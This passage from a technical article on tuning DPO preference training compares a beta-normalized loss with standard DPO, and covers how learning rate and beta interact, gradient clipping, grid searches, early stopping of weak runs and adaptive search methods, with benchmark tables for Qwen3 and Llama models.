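The loss also has a limit at beta zero, where ordinary DPO is the constant log 2. The bracket in the formula is zero at β = 0, so dividing it by β and letting β go to zero gives its derivative there, which is −Δ/2. Minimising this limit pushes every margin up equally, however large it already is. No finite margin is optimal, so only the optimizer and the length of training limit how far the model moves. In Kruzhilov's AdamW runs, beta zero was less stable than any positive beta. As beta grows, the loss approaches max(−Δ, 0), so pairs with a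 positive margin stop contributing to the gradient.

Under SGD, the new loss gives exactly the same updates as ordinary DPO if

lr_norm = β · lr_standard

because its gradient is 1/β times as large. Kruzhilov tested this with Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 at beta 0.01, using a learning rate of 2e-4 for the standard loss and 2e-6 for the normalized one. He trained eight pairs of runs with matching seeds.

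| Measure | Standard loss | Normalized loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 54.7% | 55.5% | 0.63 |
| IFEval, whole prompts, strict | 80.1% | 81.2% | 0.11 |
| IFEval, single instructions, strict | 86.2% | 87.0% | 0.08 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Kruzhilov warns that eight pairs can't rule out a small systematic difference, and the normalized loss scored slightly higher on every win rate and IFEval measure he reports. But the two procedures are algebraically the same, so any real difference would have to come from rounding or another implementation detail. The test therefore mainly checks the code. It doesn't show how the learning rate should change when beta does, because both losses used the same beta.

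The normalized loss builds in the constant-product rule under SGD. Keeping lr_norm at 1e-5 while raising beta from 0.01 to 0.02 is the same as lowering the ordinary learning rate from 1e-3 to 5e-4. These are the settings of Kruzhilov's main equal-product pair, and the normalized versions had the same gap in AlpacaEval scores. The normalized loss makes beta's effect on saturation easier to study, but a single learning rate still doesn't suit every beta.

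Gradient clipping can break the equivalence. In Kruzhilov's Qwen3-4B run on UltraFeedback, the gradient divided by beta had an initial norm of about 89. Capping the norm at 1 would shrink that gradient about 89-fold, but wouldn't affect the ordinary gradient at beta 0.01, because its norm is about 0.89. To keep the SGD updates the same, a developer who divides the gradient by beta also has to divide the cap by beta.

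Under Adam, the learning rate should stay the same when switching to the normalized loss. Adam already cancels the factor of beta, so applying the SGD conversion at beta 0.01 would make every step a hundred times too small. At ordinary betas, the normalized loss should therefore produce almost the same model. Normalizing helps mainly at extremely small betas, where Adam's ε would otherwise suppress the steps. It also makes a fixed clipping threshold affect the first gradients equally at every beta.

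The new loss can also make training easier to monitor. In the equal-product pair of runs, the ordinary training losses overlapped, but the normalized losses ended at −17.5 for beta 0.01 and −9.0 for beta 0.02. For the same model, normalized losses at different betas are close only while βΔ is small, so Kruzhilov goes too far in concluding that they are comparable across betas. For example, a preference pair with a margin of 30 has a normalized loss of −6.4 at beta 0.1 and −13.9 at beta 0.01. Comparing runs still requires a score that uses the same coefficient for all of them.

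### An affordable joint search

Since none of the rules is reliable, varying both settings is safer. A reasonable first grid has three values of each, spaced by equal factors, because proportional changes to a learning rate matter more than fixed increments. Here, the grid could combine learning rates of 1.5e-7, 5e-7 and 1.5e-6 with betas of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Mahadik and colleagues spaced their shared values by factors of two, and many of their best settings were on the edge of the grid. Wider spacing makes it less likely that the best setting is on the edge, but it locates the optimum less precisely.

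If the best setting is still on an edge of the grid, the next step is to add a complete row or column beyond that edge. For example, if the lowest beta works best, the developer should test a lower one at all three learning rates. Testing it only at the best rate so far would assume that the best learning rate doesn't change with beta, which is what the grid is meant to test.

When the goal is a good conversational model, Mahadik and colleagues recommend choosing a setting by its scores on several chat benchmarks, then checking other benchmarks for lost abilities. In their Qwen3 grids on Dolci, the average rank correlation between pairs of chat benchmarks ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, depending on model size, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 between pairs of static benchmarks. But for Llama 3.1-8B, the AlpacaEval ranking of settings was very different from the rankings on the other three chat benchmarks,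 which had an average correlation of 0.92 with one another.

A KL estimate beside each score helps in choosing what to try next. If a run scores badly and its KL is high, the next run should use a lower learning rate, a larger beta or fewer steps. If the KL is near zero, the model probably hasn't moved enough. A few hundred prompts are enough for a rough estimate, so the estimate adds little compute to a run.

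### Stopping weak runs early

Developers can save more compute by evaluating every setting partway through training and finishing only the most promising runs. Mahadik and colleagues measured how well early rankings predicted the final ones. The table gives the rank correlations after about 30% of training, for all benchmarks on Dolci and for chat benchmarks on UltraFeedback.

| Qwen3 size | Dolci, all benchmarks | UltraFeedback, chat benchmarks |
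|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 8B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 14B | 0.63 | 0.65 |

When the 4B model was trained on Dolci, the setting that led after 600 of 2,031 steps was also the best at the end. Reusing the best setting from the 1.7B model would have given the worst result. Short runs on the target model can therefore be a better way to choose a setting than a full search on a smaller model.

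Choosing from earlier checkpoints is riskier. For the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation was only 0.08 after about 20% of training but rose to 0.72 by 30%. On the Llama grids, choosing after about 20% of training found the eventual winner at 3B and 8B, but at 1B the eventual winner didn't lead until step 1,400. Keeping several candidates is therefore safer than keeping only the leader.

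The learning-rate schedule partly explains why the first 30% of training is so informative. If the learning rate warms up over the first tenth of the run and then decays linearly, the first 30% of steps account for about 45% of the learning rate summed over the whole run. The runs in the study followed the schedule for full training throughout, so a developer who wants to use these results should also set the schedule for a full run and pause at 30%. A separate short run that decays to zero would have a smaller summed learning rate.

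Early rankings may also be biased. Under Adam, beta has little effect until pairs begin to saturate, so an early checkpoint may understate the differences between betas and favour learning rates that later move the model too far. The early and final scores come from the same runs, with one seed per setting, so the correlations measure how well an early score predicts the final score of the same run. An early score may be worse at predicting the final score of a repeat with another seed.

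Stopping the weaker settings early can still save a lot of compute. Training nine settings to 30% takes as much compute as 2.7 full runs, and finishing the best three adds 2.1, for a total of 4.8 instead of nine. The 8B runs on Dolci averaged about 105 H100 GPU-hours of training each, so at that rate the total falls from about 950 hours to 505, excluding evaluation.

### Adaptive search

Adaptive methods use earlier results to decide what to try next. Mahadik and colleagues compared four of them with random search. TPE and CQR train each setting to the end and use the results to propose new ones. ASHA stops weak runs early. BOHB does too, but also learns which settings to propose.

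Mahadik and colleagues compared the searches by simulation, without new training. They fitted four models to their Qwen3 results to predict the chat score of any setting within the tested range. They simulated each search 25 times, allowing two runs in parallel and enough time for eight full runs in sequence, or about 16 in total. Chat scores are in standard deviations, averaged over the four benchmarks. Random search typically reached about 1.1, and the table gives the improvement over it under one of the fitted models, a Gaussian process.

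| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| CQR | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| ASHA | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| BOHB | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

CQR was the only method that clearly beat random search under all four fitted models, with average improvements of 0.08 to 0.16. The best method varied with model size, and none had a clear advantage at 1.7B. The simulated searches couldn't leave the tested range, so they don't show whether an adaptive method would find a better setting outside it. The budgets also didn't count evaluation, which favours ASHA and BOHB because they need scores at intermediate checkpoints.

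No method did detectably better than random search when there was only enough compute for about two full runs. The compute usually ran out before the adaptive methods had enough results to guide their search. Mahadik and colleagues didn't include a grid in the comparison, so their results don't show that adaptive search would beat a nine-run grid with early stopping. For a team with compute for fewer than ten full runs, the grid has the practical advantage of also showing how the best learning rate changes with beta.
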